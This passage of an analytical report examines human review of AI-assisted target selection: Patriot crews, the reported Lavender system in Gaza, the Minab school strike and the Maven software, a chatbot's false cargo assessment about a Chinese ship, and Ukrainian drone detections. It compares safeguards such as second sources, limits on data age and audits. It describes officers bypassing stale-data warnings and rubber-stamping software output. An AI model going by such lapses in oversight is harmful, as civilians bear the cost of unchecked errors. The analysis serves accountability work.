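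Hawley spent much of his career trying to improve Patriot training and ended up doubting that training was enough. He wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people who supervise nearly autonomous systems. In his view, it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably, because they are poor at staying alert and at quickly rebuilding their understanding of a situation.

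Team training improved performance in simulations, and short periods of manual work helped people notice automation failures. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, although training may not explain that difference. These results show that people can get better at supervision, but not that a trained crew would catch nearly every error after six uneventful hours.

The Army never fully adopted the training Hawley recommended, so his evidence does not prove that good training would fail. He also points to organisations that perform reliably in unpredictable conditions, including air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. But controllers and flight-deck crews handle real aircraft every day and quickly see the results of their decisions. A missile crew may never fire in combat, so it has to get most of that experience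 from exercises.

Even a modest improvement in how often operators catch errors would save lives. If a system wrongly selects ten friendly aircraft and training raises the share that operators catch from 50% to 80%, two aircraft are lost instead of five. If a second person with a separate source of information catches half of the remaining errors, the expected loss falls to one. If both people rely on the same faulty screen, the second may catch none of the errors the first missed. Training therefore works best when each person has a different source of information to check.

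## Human checks on AI-assisted target selection in recent wars

Officers who approve attacks from a list of proposed targets usually have more time than a missile crew. In the best-known cases since 2023, a person had to approve each attack and so had a chance to catch the error. That chance depended on what the officer could see besides the software's output or the database entry, and on whether anyone had time to look.

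### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Keating (2026) recounts in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the officers often served as a "rubber stamp" even though the system made errors as much as 10% of the time.

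At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. If 10% were wrong, 100 of those people would not be militants. Checking the person's sex would catch only the women among them. A man who shared a fighter's name, or who now used a fighter's old phone, would pass. To catch such errors, an officer would need evidence that Lavender had not already used, such as a recent photograph or a recorded call, and more than 20 seconds to examine it.

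The 10% figure reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. A random sample of 300 would put the true rate between about 7% and 13%, which is precise enough for planning. But the figure also depends on how the checkers classified people with loose ties to Hamas, such as police officers or civil defence workers.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the software only cross-references intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who ran the West Point survey, also think the early reporting was probably wrong. Part of the disagreement may be between rules and practice, since a military can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Records of how long officers kept each file open and how many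 names they rejected would settle much of the dispute, but the military does not appear to have published any.

### The school in Minab

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports, and can suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of strikes in Iraq and Syria. Those strikes hit more than 85 targets, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The war with Iran was far larger. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

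On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a US Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the same compound, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

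The US target database still listed the site as military, and people had several chances to correct the entry. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* summarises what three sources told CNN, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes the review that normally comes last.

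| When | Chance to notice the school | Why the entry stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 2013 to 2016 | Satellite images show a new wall and separate entrances | Nobody updated the database |
| 2019 | An analyst records the changes | The analyst's tool had no link to the target database (The Decoder) |
| Weeks before the war | Analysts update thousands of entries | They put moving targets and immediate threats first, and leave fixed sites such as this one (Harici) |
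| Approval of the target list | The database warns that the entry is out of date | Senior officers bypass the warnings to save time (Harici) |
| 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Reviewers confirm that each target is legitimate | It is unclear whether anyone compared old and new images (Albergotti) |

Human reviewers could have caught the error before approving the target, because it was stationary and evidence that it was a school was easy to find. The school had a website, and Albergotti notes that even Iranian business listings included it. Satellite images from December 2025 showed dozens of children in the yard. But a reviewer who looked only at the database entry and an old photograph would have had little reason to doubt the target.

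Earlier reviews may have made the entry look more reliable. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote in a letter to the Defense Secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns. Old information appears current if each review renews an entry's date without a new look at the site.

The pace of the attack is weaker evidence than it seems that speed mattered. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many reviewers work at once, and fixed sites can be on a list for years. Two of CNN's sources provide better evidence. They said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike.

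Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war. None of its specialists reviewed the Minab site, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article, from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

### Whether Maven played a part

Reports conflict on the software's role. The Decoder writes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that the mistake at Minab was probably an ordinary human error and not the result of new technology.

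Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later reported a larger role for Maven, saying it had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan writes that officials involved in the internal review listed overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts among the causes.

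These accounts can be reconciled. The false entry was years old, so Maven did not create it, but Maven may have drawn on it and ranked the site among the targets to hit. Bloomberg also found that some Central Command staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. If so, they made an error of omission, relying on a check that the software may never have been designed to perform.

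Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That is a fair defence against the claim that Maven chose a school by itself, but it doesn't settle whether the company and the military had made clear to users what Maven did not check.

### What investigators found and what the military changed

The Pentagon has published no findings on the strike. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that two people briefed on a preliminary inquiry told CNN in March that Central Command had created the strike's coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

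An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the military had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts re-examine all the intelligence about a strike. One US official said that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this stage, but Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. The sources also said that only a handful of officers could see what the inquiry's interviews had revealed, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

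The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military also added more public information and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

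These changes address the right problem, but Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst sees a flag in Maven and nobody changes the database entry, the warning can be lost, as the 2019 note was. The military has not published how many wrong targets the new check catches or how many valid ones it wrongly flags. Reviewers also have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is valid, so the military needs to measure what the check misses.

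### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026 an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four sources told them the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

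Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the sequence from CNN's account:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the result into the standard format of an intelligence report.
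4. The analyst circulated the report, and forces began to prepare.

The third step made the mistake harder to catch. Officers are used to trusting documents in that format, and nothing in the published account suggests that the report disclosed how the analyst produced it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their data, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". A simple safeguard would be to attach the original manifest to the report and mark every conclusion that came from software, so the next reader could check those conclusions against the manifest.

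Human review caught the error in this case, but only narrowly. The reason officials looked again is not publicly known, so it could have been a routine check or luck. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, which is plausible, but CNN's account does not show whether the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer unchecked or checked it and still got it wrong. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

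### Machine detections in Ukraine

Ukrainian operators use software that finds vehicles in video that is minutes or seconds old. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers software identifies about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. If an operator took 30 seconds to confirm each detection, this would take 100 hours a week, or about three full-time people. That total is manageable, but detections arrive in bursts during an attack, when operators are busiest.

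Outdated data matter less here, since the operator can see the vehicle on the screen. Mistakes are more likely to come from decoys, wrecks and friendly vehicles, which can look like enemy ones because both armies use some of the same Soviet designs. An operator can look for heat from an engine, compare the position with a map of friendly units, or ask another drone crew for a view from another angle. Several drones may also film the same tank, so the software or the operator has to recognise duplicates.

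If 5% of the 12,000 detections were wrong and operators rejected nine in ten of those, they would still pass 60 false targets a week. Both rates are assumptions, and Ukraine does not appear to have published real ones. Without them, the detection count measures the software's output but not how well people check it.

Some attack drones complicate the check further because they fly the last part of their route without a link to the operator, which jamming would cut. The operator therefore has to confirm the target before handing over control. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, which is that a weapon will fly accurately to the wrong place if its users choose the wrong place.

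### Comparing four checks

Armed forces could add several kinds of check to a target list. They would have helped to different degrees in the three disputed cases.

| Check | Lavender, as reported | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second source | Could expose a mistaken identity | A recent image or the school's website would probably have exposed the error | A direct look at the manifest would probably have exposed it |
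| Limit on the age of data | Useful where a phone or address had changed hands | Would have stopped the strike if officers could not bypass it | No help, because the conclusion was new |
| Cap on approvals per person | More time for each name | More time, but useful only with newer information | No help with a single report |
| Sampling audit | Reportedly produced the 10% figure | Could have shown that many entries were out of date | Unlikely to have picked out this report in time |

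A second source is the most useful of the four, provided it is independent of the database entry. Some targeting experts cited by The Decoder want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person. If such a check flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, the extra work would be 25 hours, or about three shifts. Public maps have gaps, and an enemy could add a false school to one, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal of the target.

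A limit on the age of data is easy to automate, but it has to block targets based on old data, not just warn about them. The database flagged old entries before the Minab strike, but senior officers went ahead. A total block might remove hundreds of targets on the first day of a war, so commanders would demand a way around it. As a compromise, a named officer could override the block for one target at a time after recording a reason, so officers could not dismiss many warnings at once.

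Caps on how many targets each officer can approve protect the time needed for a real review. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. If an officer must spend half an hour on each target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, or 63 officers working one shift each. The Pentagon could staff that for a campaign it had planned in advance, especially since reviewers can check fixed sites before the war begins, but it would be harder for targets that appear during the fighting.

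An audit measures the quality of the whole list. In a random sample of 100 entries from a list of 1,000, a problem that affects 30% of entries would show up about 30 times, but a single school listed by mistake would have only a 10% chance of being included. An audit before the Iran war could have shown commanders that the list needed work, even if it missed Minab. An audit is also the only one of the four checks that shows how well the others are working.

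The US military already has a procedure that resembles a second-source check. Under its doctrine, commanders can ask for "target vetting", in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab. Making vetting compulsory for fixed targets would be a small burden, because analysts have the most time to check those.

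### The argument before Congress

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern is that the software can produce targets faster than people can verify them, making approval a formality.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson for Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing a whole campaign could give the enemy time to recover.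 A narrower rule could pause only strikes that rely on the same kind of evidence as the one that caused the harm. After Minab, it would have paused strikes on fixed sites with old entries.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders authorise every strike. The military also presents the software as a way to do sound work faster. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes a military statement that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed.

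Minab gives this argument some support. People missed changes between satellite images that software could have compared, and Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the same error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Better software could reduce such failures.

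A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes if the number of strikes rises. For example, a 1% error rate over 300 strikes means three mistakes, while a 0.5% rate over 1,000 strikes means five. A commander's approval of the Minab target doesn't show that the approval was a useful check, because it was given despite the database's warnings. The critics have the stronger case on what counts as control, and the Pentagon has a good case for using software to find contradictions. Both arguments support using some of the time the software saves to check targets instead of adding more.

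### Anonymous sources and unpublished inquiries

Most public information about these cases comes from journalists and a few anonymous officials. These sources can reveal what a military would prefer to hide, as they did with the Chinese ship, but they may also have a stake in the story. An intelligence officer may prefer to blame commanders, a commander may prefer to blame an old database, and a software company may want to avoid losing customers.

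Harici and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) both describe the bypassed warnings, but they rely on the same three CNN sources, so they are not independent confirmation. The outdated entry is better established, because satellite images, several news organisations' sources and leaks from the preliminary inquiry all support it. Much less evidence supports the claim that Maven recommended the school.

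Investigators with access to classified files can answer questions that journalists cannot, such as who opened the Minab entry, what they saw and how long they looked. The public benefits only if the findings are published. More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) found that officials had still not given a final account, and the inquiry remained unpublished in late October. President Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". Kaine's letter asked how analysts can report doubts about a target and what happens after they do. The Pentagon could answer both questions without revealing secrets about Minab.

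As with the shootdowns, even a full report on Minab would describe only a failure. None of the three militaries appears to publish how many proposed targets its reviewers rejected, or how many of those rejections were right.
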